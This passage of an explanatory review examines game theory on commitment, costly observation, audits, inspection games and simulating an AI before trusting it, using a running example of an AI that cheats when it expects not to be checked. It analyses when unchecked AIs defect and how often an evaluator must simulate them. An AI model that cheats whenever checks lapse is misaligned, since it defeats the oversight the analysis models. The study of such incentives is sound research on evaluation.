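| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both players choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is also C, so the leader gets 3.20 and the follower gets 4.80. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can play S. The follower's best response is then also S, and the leader gets 4.80. Being able to commit therefore raises the leader's payoff by 1.60 but, unlike in the trust game, lowers the follower's.

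Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that the leader loses the advantage of moving first in pure-strategy equilibria if the follower sees the leader's move through a signal with even the slightest chance of error. The outcomes of these equilibria are the same as those of the game in which both players move at once. The result requires that every signal can occur after every move, and that the follower has only one best response to each move.

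Suppose there were a pure equilibrium in which the leader played S. The follower would know this, so she would assume any C signal was wrong and play S whatever the signal showed. But then the leader could do better by switching to C and getting 6.40, so this can't be an equilibrium. The reasoning is the same as in the trust game, except that the follower ignores a free signal instead of declining to buy one.

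Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the error is small. Huck and Müller work out the mixed equilibria of their own game. In one of them, where the signal is wrong 1% of the time, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1%. The follower always plays S after an S signal. A C signal is equally likely to be a true report of C or a false report of S, so the follower is indifferent after seeing one. She then plays S about 49% of the time, which is just enough to make the leader indifferent too. The leader averages about 4.78, almost the full 4.80.

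The leader's occasional C, like Bobble's occasional theft, leaves the other player something to learn. In a pure equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader has done, so she has no use for the signal. In a mixed equilibrium, she knows only the probabilities and can learn from the signal, which gives the leader a reason to care about what she sees.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the question to any number of leaders and followers. Some outcomes of the error-free game do not depend on threats a player would not want to carry out. For generic payoffs, small errors leave at least one of these outcomes approximately intact.

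### When the follower has to pay to look

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) replaced the unreliable signal with a fee, which makes its model very similar to the trust game with simulation. The follower sees the leader's move perfectly if she pays the fee; otherwise, she learns nothing. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, summarise Várdy's two main results. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader loses the whole value of commitment, however small the fee. But if the fee is low enough, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps all of it.

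Huck and Müller's payoffs illustrate both results. Suppose the follower can pay 0.08 marks to see the leader's move. "Both play C" is a pure equilibrium, in which the follower doesn't pay to look. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader plays C 5% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. The leader gets 4.80 by playing S. Playing C earns 6.40 if the follower doesn't look and 3.20 if she does, which also averages 4.80. The leader therefore does as well as if the follower always saw the move for free, just as Bobble gets the full 25 in the simulation equilibrium.

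This depends on the leader having a limited number of moves. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) found that in many standard games, a small observation cost leaves both players with the same payoffs as if the leader's move were invisible. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that the leader in these games can choose from a continuous range, such as any level of output, and that under certain conditions there are then no mixed equilibria. This is usually because the leader's average profit has a single peak, so there is one best quantity and no reason to randomise. Bobble has only two options, an honest AI and a thief. A supplier deciding how much care to put into a product might be closer to the continuous case, and the approach to full cooperation at low cost might then fail.

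Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment can regain its value if the players are not perfectly rational. One way to model this is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The follower is then always somewhat unsure what the leader has done.

The value of commitment can also depend on what the follower pays to see. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares contests, where the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, with tournaments, where she can pay to see how effective that effort was. The value of commitment disappears in the contest at any positive observation cost, but it survives in the tournament if the cost is small. This makes sense if effectiveness depends partly on luck, because a follower who has correctly predicted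 the leader's effort still doesn't know how effective it was.

The result for contests may depend on the follower having to choose between full observation and none. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower decide how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

### How certain can the evaluator be?

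Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think the negative results are fragile because in each of them, even without looking, the follower is completely certain of what the leader has done. They consider this unrealistic, since in practice people have at least some doubt about others' rationality, preferences and beliefs. With any such doubt, the follower may learn something useful by looking, so the leader again has a reason to influence what she sees.

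This is an objection to step 1 of the argument about Alice. Suppose 10% of AI companies would steal whatever the incentives, and Alice cannot tell which ones. The information is then worth 10 to her even if all the other companies cooperate. She will therefore pay the fee of 7 every time, even without a commitment to do so, and every company that responds to incentives will always cooperate.

But it doesn't make Alice's deals any safer overall. If only 3% of companies were incorrigible and all the others cooperated, the information would be worth just 3, so she would stop simulating. The others would then start to steal, until the total reached 7%. The overall defection rate is therefore at least 7% in every equilibrium, whatever share of companies is incorrigible.

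Alice might also be mistaken. If she believed that 10% of AIs were dishonest when none were, she would simulate every time, and Bobble would always cooperate. This is not an equilibrium, because her belief is wrong, but it could last for a while. After a few hundred simulations that all found nothing wrong, however, she would have good reason to change her mind, and she would again be tempted to save the fee.

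### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. In the main sessions, 120 economics students played the game above for real money. Each kept the role of leader or follower for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The signal was always correct for one group of 40, wrong 1% of the time for another, and wrong 10% of the time for the last. The players drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether a signal would be wrong. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the 10% error rate.

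| Signal error | Rounds | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round | Stackelberg outcome, all rounds | Cournot outcome, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

Bagwell's prediction looked reasonable in the first round at the 10% error rate, when most leaders played C, but play moved towards the Stackelberg outcome with experience. Followers mostly treated the signal as the move itself. In the games with errors, they chose C in only 16 of 212 decisions after an S signal. Leaders learned that followers would respond to the signal, so they played S. Oddly, leaders played S more consistently with a 1% error rate than with none. Huck and Müller suspect that the students in the error-free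 group understood the game after two rounds and became bored.

The experiment is strong evidence against the pure equilibrium as a prediction of what experienced players do, but weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. Leaders' choices in the last round were statistically consistent with the mixed equilibrium. But it also predicts that followers randomise after a C signal, and there were too few C signals to test this properly. Theoretical work also disagrees about which outcome to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's method of choosing between equilibria picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome, whereas Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that most of the evolutionary and learning processes that others have applied to Bagwell's example lead to the Cournot outcome.

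Unlike Alice, these followers received the signal for free, so they could respond to it without asking whether it was worth having. Alice has to pay every time, and whenever a report comes back clean, she sees what she could have saved. *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) is a closer test. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders in that experiment kept the value of commitment when observation costs were low and lost it when they were high. This fits the mixed equilibrium, which exists only at low costs, but not the prediction that any cost eliminates the value of commitment.

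In other experiments that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe, chance decided whether the follower saw the leader's move, and leaders generally gained more from moving first when the follower was more likely to see it. Here theory allows the leader to commit even in a pure equilibrium, because the follower cannot choose to stop looking. In the trust game, the equivalent would be for someone other than Alice to choose which AIs to simulate and give her the results. If they simulated at least five in six, Bobble could do no better than always cooperate, and Alice could safely trust the unchecked AIs.

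## Audits and inspections: the same problem in economics

If someone other than Alice decided which AIs to simulate, she couldn't skip a simulation to save the fee. Economists who study loans, insurance and taxes long assumed, similarly, that both sides agree in advance when a check will take place. They call the party who acts and knows more the agent, and the party who relies on the agent the principal. They first studied which checks a principal should promise to make, and later whether the principal would want to keep the promise.

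### Checks agreed in advance

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) tries to explain why ordinary loans are so simple. A bond pays a fixed sum whether the firm has a good year or an average one, although the firm and investor could share risk better if the payment varied with the firm's income. His explanation is that the firm already knows its income, but outsiders have to verify it, which is accurate but uses resources. Economists call this costly state verification, where the "state" is how things have turned out.

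In Townsend's model, before the firm earns anything, the two sides agree when its income will be verified and what it will pay in each case. The firm then learns its income and announces whether there will be verification. If there isn't, the payment must be a fixed sum, because otherwise the firm would claim whatever income carried the smallest payment. If there is, the payment and the cost of verification must total less than that fixed sum, or the firm would never ask for verification. Under some further assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, Townsend proves that the best such contract requires verification only when income is below a threshold. This resembles a bond, where a firm that cannot pay the fixed sum declares bankruptcy and lets outsiders examine its books. It also resembles an insurance policy with a deductible, where the customer files a claim only for a large enough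 loss.

Townsend then shows that it can be better to verify claims at random. Suppose a firm earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and owes an investor 60 or 20 respectively. Verification costs 5, and a firm caught lying loses everything. If every claim of a bad year were verified, the firm would keep 40 after a good year by being honest and nothing by lying, which is a stronger deterrent than necessary. If only a random half of the claims were verified, a lying firm would keep 80 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 40, the same as honesty, so a firm that doesn't mind risk has no reason to lie, and verification costs half as much. Even fewer checks would deter a firm that dislikes risk.

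Economists have since found that random audits are best under very general conditions in both taxation and insurance. They have also found that it helps to reward people whose audits show they told the truth, because anyone who lies gives up the chance of that reward.

However, all these arrangements depend on the checks going ahead. An investor gains nothing by checking a firm that is sure to be honest, just as Alice gains nothing by simulating an AI that is sure to cooperate. Townsend's firm bears the cost of verification, but both sides would still gain by skipping it and sharing the 5 saved, and firms that expected this would lie. A contract that fixes the rate of checks might prevent this if a court could enforce it, but many real contracts give one party the right to audit without fixing how often that party will use it.

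### Auditing without commitment

In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) looked for the best contract when a principal cannot commit to auditing an agent. The agent produces something for the principal, at a cost that may be high or low. The contract has to make it worthwhile for the agent to comply and for the principal to carry out the audit afterwards.

Suppose *q* units are worth 50*q* − *q*²/2 to the buyer, so each extra unit is worth a little less than the last. The supplier's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 30 per unit, and only the supplier knows which. A buyer who knew the cost and paid exactly that would order 30 units from a low-cost supplier and 20 from a high-cost one. Without that knowledge, the moves are:

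1. The buyer offers a choice of two deals, 30 units at 20 each or 20 units at 30 each.
2. The supplier picks one.
3. If the supplier picks the high-cost deal, the buyer decides whether to spend 25 on an audit.
4. If the audit reveals a low-cost supplier, it has to repay the overcharge of 200 and pay the buyer a fine of 50.

In equilibrium, some low-cost suppliers lie. If none did, the buyer would never audit, and they would all start to lie. If they all lied, half of the high-cost claims would be false, so the buyer would always audit and lying would be unprofitable. An audit recovers 250 from a liar, so it breaks even when one high-cost claim in ten is false, which means that one low-cost supplier in nine lies. The buyer audits 80% of high-cost claims, which leaves a liar with an average profit of 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 50 = 0.

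The buyer can reduce the lying by making audits more profitable. If the high-cost deal is for 21 units instead of 20, a liar overcharges by 210 and an audit recovers 260. The buyer is then willing to audit at a lower rate of lying, so the share of low-cost suppliers who lie falls from 11.1% to 10.6%. The extra unit costs 30 and is worth only 29.5, but the buyer's average profit still rises slightly, from 311.1 to 311.4. The best order is almost exactly 21 units. The audit rate also has to rise, to about 81%, because the larger overcharge is more tempting.

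As Khalil describes, the high-cost agent produces more than it would if the principal knew its cost, and the principal audits more often than it would with commitment. In the example, a buyer who could commit would audit slightly less than 80% of high-cost claims, nobody would lie, and the buyer would average 315. Khalil also finds that neither type of agent earns an information rent, the extra profit that private knowledge can bring. Normally a principal has to choose between paying this rent and accepting inefficient output. If no audits were possible in the example, the buyer would order only 10 units from a high-cost supplier, to limit what a low-cost supplier could gain by lying. With audits but no commitment, Khalil's principal instead trades efficiency against non-compliance, and so orders too much rather than too little.

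The supplier's choice of deal also affects what the buyer knows when deciding whether to audit. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) shows that it is generally better for the supplier to report to a mediator, who then selects a contract at random, than to choose between deals directly. The buyer sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much the buyer learns and keep auditing worthwhile.

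Hiring an auditor can create another problem, because the agent may bribe the auditor. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that an auditor can be useless if their independence is easy enough to compromise, and that even stiff penalties for fraud may not make auditing worthwhile. Under better conditions, *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can make up for its lack of commitment by delegating tax audits to a manager with suitable incentives.

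### Tax returns

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde applied the same idea to taxes in 1986. In their model, the tax authority reads each return and then decides whether to audit it, without having committed to an audit policy.

Suppose the tax rate is 30%, an audit costs the authority $600, and a taxpayer caught hiding income pays the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. An audit then brings in 60 cents for every dollar hidden, so it breaks even when the taxpayer has hidden $1,000. In an equilibrium where people with different incomes file different returns, each of them hides exactly $1,000. The authority would not audit if they hid less, so they would hide more, and it would audit every return if they hid more, so they would stop hiding income.

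The authority also has to audit low returns more often than high ones, or richer people would copy poorer people's returns. In this example, the audit rate is zero for the highest return and 50% × (1 − *e*^(−*d*/1000)) for a return *d* dollars below it. The rate is about 32% at $1,000 below the top and close to 50% at $5,000 below. At a 50% audit rate, hiding a dollar of income saves 30 cents in tax and costs an average of 30 cents in back tax and fines.

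The authority can work out anyone's true income by adding $1,000 to the income they report, so it learns nothing new from an audit. It audits because it needs proof to collect the money. Alice can walk out without proof, so simulation is useful to her only if she is unsure what Bobble's AI will do.

Audits also often come too late to prevent harm, because they uncover past acts or hidden facts, such as a supplier's costs. In Kovařík and colleagues' simulation games, Alice can refuse the deal before any harm is done. If she does, Bobble loses only the 25 it would have earned honestly. A legislature, however, can make a fine as large as it likes, so a heavier fine might seem an easy way to secure compliance.

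### The inspection game

The simplest model of fines is the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule while the other decides whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice first. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, use a version about theft. Stealing is worth 5 to the thief, and a thief who is inspected pays a penalty of 6. An inspection costs the inspector 5 and earns a reward of 10 if it uncovers a theft. With the inspector's payoff first:

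| | Citizen obeys | Citizen steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −5, 0 | 5, −1 |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |

There is no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the citizen steals, the inspector wants to inspect. The citizen would then rather obey, which makes the inspector want to stop, and the citizen then wants to steal again. Both therefore have to randomise. The inspector is indifferent when the chance of theft times the reward of 10 equals the cost of 5, so the citizen steals half the time. The citizen is indifferent when the chance of inspection times the penalty of 6 equals the gain of 5, so the inspector inspects 83% of the time. In general:

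- Theft rate = cost of an inspection ÷ reward for uncovering a theft
- Inspection rate = gain from theft ÷ penalty

The penalty appears only in the second formula, just as the amount Bobble could steal affected only Alice's simulation rate in the trust game. Raising the penalty from 6 to 25 cuts the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and leaves the theft rate at 50%. At first, a heavier penalty would deter thieves, but inspectors would then find less theft and inspect less often, until stealing was as attractive as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known in 1989. It contradicts the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which a heavier penalty reduces crime because the chance of being caught stays fixed.

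The result holds only for penalties above 5. A smaller penalty would not deter theft even if inspection were certain, so raising the penalty from 4 to 6 would cut the theft rate from 100% to 50%. An inspector who could announce an inspection rate and stick to it could also keep thefts from returning. The result also depends on who receives the fine. If the inspector kept it instead of earning a fixed reward, the theft rate would be 5 divided by the fine, or 83% for a fine of 6 and 20% for a fine of 25. A larger fine would therefore reduce lying in the buyer's contract and evasion in the tax example, where the party paying for the audit also collects the fine. Tsebelis's result applies to inspectors such as police officers, whose rewards may depend little on the length of a prison sentence.

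Rauhut and Junker cite several field studies that find punishment reduces crime and several that do not. They also cite a 2003 review in which Doob and Webster concluded that the severity of sentences makes no consistent difference. Findings of no effect fit Tsebelis's argument, but they could also arise because potential criminals take little notice of sentences. Experimenters can separate these explanations by also recording the inspectors' behaviour.

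### Inspection games in the laboratory

Rauhut ran such an experiment with 196 students in Leipzig (*Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, 2009). The students earned money in a quiz and were then assigned the role of citizen or inspector for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer randomly grouped two citizens with two inspectors. Each citizen could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10, and each inspector could pay to check one citizen. The other payoffs were those in the table above. The penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. Five sessions started with the lighter penalty and five with the heavier one.

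Rauhut and Junker report the range covering the middle half of the round-by-round averages:

| | Equilibrium prediction | Light penalty first | Heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

As predicted, inspectors checked less often when the penalty was heavier, even though the penalty didn't affect their own earnings. But inspections fell much less than predicted, and theft fell too. In *Crime and Punishment*, an earlier presentation of the results, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the heavier penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. The theory predicted no change in theft and a fall of 63 points in inspections.

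Both groups also could have earned more. Under the lighter penalty, citizens stole more than half the time, so inspecting was profitable, but inspectors inspected only slightly more than half the time. Under the heavier penalty, theft lost money on average whenever the inspection rate was above 20%. Inspectors checked far more often than that, yet between a third and a half of citizens still stole.

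Rauhut and Junker used computer simulations to look for an explanation. Their simulated players knew nothing about each other's payoffs and responded only to how often they had met theft or inspection so far. Without random error, average behaviour came close to the equilibrium, although theft and inspection rates swung widely around it. This suggests that players can approach the equilibrium on average without reasoning about each other's incentives, as long as they learn accurately from experience. The simulations matched the students' behaviour best when random error made up about half of each decision. With that much error, a heavier penalty does reduce crime, so Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational.

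That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Rauhut and Junker tried only two kinds of error and acknowledge that their results depend on which kind they chose. The students also had little to learn from, since each saw only their own group's decisions and had 15 rounds to adjust to each penalty. Rauhut found that they learned slowly, so some of the effect on theft might fade with more experience, but this experiment was too short to tell.

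The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more for each theft they uncover will reduce theft without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 participants and found that theft fell but inspections rose. As with the penalty, people responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's, whereas the theory predicts that they respond only to the other side's.

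### Fines and bonuses

Fines should deter more reliably when the inspector collects them, but bonuses that the inspector has to pay can increase shirking. Suppose an employer pays a wage of 20 unless an inspection costing 5 shows that the worker has shirked. The employer is indifferent about inspecting when the worker shirks 25% of the time. If a worker caught shirking also has to pay the employer a fine of 5, the equilibrium shirking rate falls to 5/25, or 20%. If the employer instead has to pay a bonus of 5 whenever an inspection finds the worker working, inspections become more expensive, and the employer will only carry them out if shirking is more common. The equilibrium shirking rate then rises to 10/25, or 40%.

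Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested these predictions in *Encouraging compliance*. Fines reduced non-compliance, as expected, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts. *Bankers, beware*, the Nottingham School of Economics' 2011 account of the research, gives some of the results. More than 100 volunteers played as employers and workers, in pairs that changed at random between rounds. Fines almost halved shirking and bonuses slightly increased it, compared with a version that had neither. Employers inspected less often when they knew they might have to pay a bonus, which offset any encouragement the bonus gave workers. Employers and workers together earned almost 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less with fines than when there were neither fines nor bonuses.

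In these experiments, the rules determined when a worker received a bonus or paid a fine. In a separate experiment on repeated inspection games, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) let employers decide. When employers could reward or punish only after an inspection, rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well. When they could do so without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards.

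## Games in which evaluation helps one player or harms both

Bobble is better off when Alice can simulate its AI, but taxpayers who hide income would rather the authority could not audit them. The trust game is a favourable case because only a lack of trust prevents a deal, and the theorem on generalised trust games covers only games of that kind. In other games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense or leave both worse off. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues gives a small example of each. In the examples below, Alice evaluates Bob, and simulation reveals his exact action even if he chose it at random.

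### Guess the number

Alice and Bob each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, Bob pays Alice 1, and otherwise she pays him 1. In equilibrium, both pick at random, so Alice wins one round in ten and loses 0.8 per round on average.

Suppose Alice can simulate Bob for a fee of 0.5. She learns his number, wins every round and keeps 0.5 after the fee. Bob loses 1 per round instead of winning 0.8. Unlike in the trust game, Alice simulates every time, because Bob's number stays unpredictable and knowing it is worth 1.8 to her. She would simulate even at a fee of 1.5, since losing 0.5 per round is better than losing 0.8.

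Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If Alice gets *v* in the equilibrium of the base game, she gets at least *v* in every equilibrium with simulation, and Bob gets at most −*v*, whatever the fee. Alice can always choose not to simulate and play her old strategy, which guarantees her at least *v* against anything Bob does. Being simulated never helps Bob, because Alice's best response to his exact action is also the one that hurts him most. The two payoffs no longer sum to zero when Alice simulates, because the fee goes to neither player.

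Alice's guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, she may do well only because Bob chooses a strategy that suits her, and he may choose differently once she can simulate him.

### How a free option can hurt the evaluator

The paper's "commitment game" shows how this can happen. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
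| **Alice plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for Bob whatever Alice does. She therefore plays down, and Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. Bob would prefer "up, right", which gives him 2, but Alice can't see his choice, so she will play down even if he plays right.

If Alice always simulates, Bob can play right to make her play up. She then gets 1 instead of 2, and he gets 2 instead of 1. If someone paid her 0.5 to simulate, she would always do it and end up with 1.5, which is still less than the 2 she gets when simulation is impossible.

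The free option to look can hurt Alice, even though she doesn't have to use it, because Bob chooses his action knowing she has it. If his behaviour were fixed, free information could never hurt her, since she could ignore it. Once he has played right, up is her best response, and her loss comes from his having played right. To avoid that loss, she would need to convince him that she won't look.

When simulation is free but nobody pays Alice to use it, the original equilibrium still exists but is fragile. If there is any chance that Bob plays right by mistake, simulating is strictly better for Alice than playing down without simulating. She then simulates every time, which gives Bob a reason to play right on purpose.

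A small fee doesn't protect her either. At a fee of 0.1, there are three equilibria:

- Alice plays down and Bob plays left, as before, for payoffs of 2 and 1.
- Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays down, while Bob plays right 10% of the time. They average 1.8 and 1.
- Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while Bob plays right 95% of the time. They average 0.95 and 2.

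Alice does worse than before in both new equilibria. These exist for any fee up to 2/3, and above that only the original equilibrium remains.

Kovařík and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that Várdy had already studied pure-strategy simulation, but asked what commitment is worth to the evaluated player rather than whether both players gain. The commitment game shows why these questions can have different answers. A fee might protect the evaluator better in the games Morgan and Várdy studied, which have a continuous range of choices. In those games, even a small fee removes the value of commitment.

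### When cooperation depends on a secret

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose Alice invites Bob to start a company with her. If he accepts, the company succeeds and earns each of them 100. Bob then puts the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives her 200 and leaves Bob with −10, because he has wasted his time. A wrong guess sends her to prison, which gives her −999 and Bob 123 (the paper cites a study of schadenfreude to explain Bob's gain).

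There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation Alice doesn't try to guess, Bob accepts, and both get 100. But if she can simulate Bob cheaply, she can learn the password and take the money. Bob expects this and turns her down, so they never start the company.

If the fee is small but positive, Bob can't refuse every time, because Alice would then have no reason to pay for the simulation, and he could safely accept. At a fee of 2, Bob accepts 2% of the time and Alice simulates ten times in eleven. She averages 2 and he averages zero. Both would be much better off if the fee were at least 100, because stealing gains Alice only 100 more than honest cooperation.

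In the trust game, simulation reveals whether Bob plans to cheat. Here Bob has no way to cheat, and simulation reveals his password, which Alice could use against him. Choosing the password at random doesn't protect him from pure-strategy simulation, which predicts the result of the random choice, but it does protect him from simulation that reveals only the probabilities.

### When the best fee is neither low nor high

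Kovařík and colleagues combine guess-the-number with the password example to construct a game in which both players want simulation to be fairly expensive. Alice and Bob can each walk out, in which case both get nothing. If they stay, Bob chooses between two games:

- In the guessing game, Alice has to guess a number from a very large range. She pays Bob 150 if she is wrong, and he pays her 150 if she is right.
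- In the joint project, both get 100 if Alice is honest. If she knows Bob's password, she can take 200 instead.

The paper does not give Bob's payoff if Alice steals from him, so the figures below use −10, as in the password example.

Without simulation, Alice walks out because Bob would choose the guessing game, which she would almost certainly lose. If simulation is free, Bob walks out because he would lose the guessing game and Alice would rob him in the joint project. Both get nothing in either case.

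At a fee of 101, simulation is slightly too expensive to be worth buying just to steal from Bob, since that would gain Alice only 100. But it is well worth buying if she expects the guessing game, where it turns a loss of 150 into a gain of 150. In equilibrium, Bob chooses the guessing game just often enough to make her indifferent:

300*g* + 100(1 − *g*) = 101

Here *g* is the probability that Bob chooses the guessing game, and the left side is the value of the information to Alice. The solution is *g* = 1/200. The paper gives 1/400, which doesn't fit its payoffs. Alice simulates about 26% of the time and otherwise trusts Bob and cooperates. Her average payoff is 98.75, and his is about 71. The paper has Alice simulating a quarter of the time and Bob averaging 75, which corresponds to Bob getting zero when she steals from him.

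Bob earns less than 100 because Alice sometimes simulates to protect herself from the guessing game, finds that he has chosen the joint project, and robs him. He would do better if the guessing game were riskier for him. If he stood to lose 300 in it instead of 150, Alice could deter him from choosing it by simulating only 15% of the time, and he would average about 84.

This equilibrium exists for fees between 100 and 180. Below 100, Alice would rather simulate than trust an unknown password, so Bob can't expect to make anything. Above 180, she loses too much in the guessing game to stay. Both players can still walk out at any fee, as in the trust game.

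### Paying the evaluator to look

A subsidy has more predictable effects because Alice then simulates every time, which makes Bob the leader. Some equilibria of the base game disappear, but whether this helps Alice depends on which equilibrium she and Bob would otherwise have played.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Suppose meeting at Alice's favourite gives her 2 and Bob 1, meeting at Bob's favourite gives her 1 and him 2, and both get 0 if they miss each other. In one equilibrium they meet at her favourite, and in another they meet at his. In a third, both randomise and average 2/3 each, because they often miss each other. With subsidised simulation, Bob goes to his favourite and Alice follows. Not counting the subsidy, she loses 1 if they would otherwise have met at her favourite, gains 1/3 if they would have randomised,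 and sees no change if they would have met at his favourite anyway.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, neither gains or loses if both swerve, and each loses 10 if they crash. With subsidised simulation, Bob drives straight and Alice swerves. The equilibrium in which Bob swerves and the mixed equilibrium both disappear.

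Kovařík and colleagues say that the mixed equilibrium in games like these is worse for both players than either pure one, which is true of the Battle of the Sexes but not of Chicken. In Chicken's mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and loses an average of 0.1, which is much better than being the only one to swerve. Alice is therefore worse off when simulation removes the mixed equilibrium, unless the subsidy is more than 0.9.

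The stag hunt has no such conflict. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, the equilibrium in which both hunt hares and the mixed equilibrium each give each hunter an expected payoff of 3. A subsidy removes these two equilibria and leaves only the one in which both hunt the stag.

### Why there is no general test

Two theorems suggest that there is no fast general method for telling whether simulation would help in a given game. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a short proof of any "yes" answer, and in co-NP if it can do this for any "no" answer. A problem is NP-hard or co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the corresponding class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

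Theorem 4 of the 2023 paper shows that, for pure-strategy simulation, it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation at a given cost adds an equilibrium in which both players do at least as well as in every equilibrium of the base game. The proof starts from an older result that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has an equilibrium that gives Alice more than some amount *x*. Kovařík and colleagues place the game inside a larger one, where the players first vote on whether to play it. Both vote to play without simulation, but with simulation both vote against, and Alice gets exactly *x*. Bob always gains from this, so simulation helps both players exactly when the original game has no equilibrium that gives Alice more than *x*. If simulation has a cost, the proof adds a game of rock-paper-scissors with stakes high enough that Alice always simulates.

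Theorem 4.2 of the 2024 paper concerns the problem of deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probabilities of Bob's actions, adds an equilibrium that is strictly better than all those of the base game. "Better" can mean better for both players, for Alice, for Bob, for a measure of their combined welfare, or for whichever of them is worse off. Kovařík and colleagues state that all five versions are NP-hard. In their proof, however, simulation helps exactly when a network does *not* contain a certain pattern, and finding that pattern is NP-hard. This shows that the problem is co-NP-hard, as in the 2023 paper, rather than NP-hard. The difference has little practical importance, because a fast method for either kind of problem would also solve the other once its answers were reversed.

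These results concern methods that must work for every possible game. They don't imply that simulation is usually harmful, or that any particular game is hard to analyse, and all the examples above are easy to solve by hand. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that it is more promising to look for classes of games in which simulation has predictable effects, as it does in trust games and zero-sum games.

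In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues are more optimistic about games with generic payoffs. Their fast method finds every equilibrium of these games when the simulation cost is low, and they conclude that one can efficiently determine whether simulation is likely to help. But this also requires knowing what would happen without simulation, and the method doesn't find the mixed equilibria of the base game. The method is therefore most useful when people already know from experience how the players behave without simulation.

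### Can the evaluated player prevent the harm?

An objection to the harmful examples is that Bob can often raise or lower the fee by hiding or explaining his robot's design. If cheap simulation would hurt him, he might simply prevent it. Kovařík and colleagues treat the fee as fixed, so they don't test this, but the examples show which fees each player would want. Leaving subsidies aside, these are:

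| Game | Best fee for Alice | Best fee for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | As low as possible | Anything under 20 |
| Guess the number | As low as possible | Over 1.8 |
| Commitment game | Over 2/3 | Under 2/3 |
| Password | At least 100 | At least 100 |
| Choice of two games | Just over 100 | Between 100 and 180 |

The objection is strongest for the password example, because both players want a high fee. Bob can hide whatever would reveal his password, and Alice has no reason to stop him. In guess-the-number, Bob also wants to hide his code, but Alice wants to read it, so the result depends on whether he can hide it faster than she can improve her analysis.

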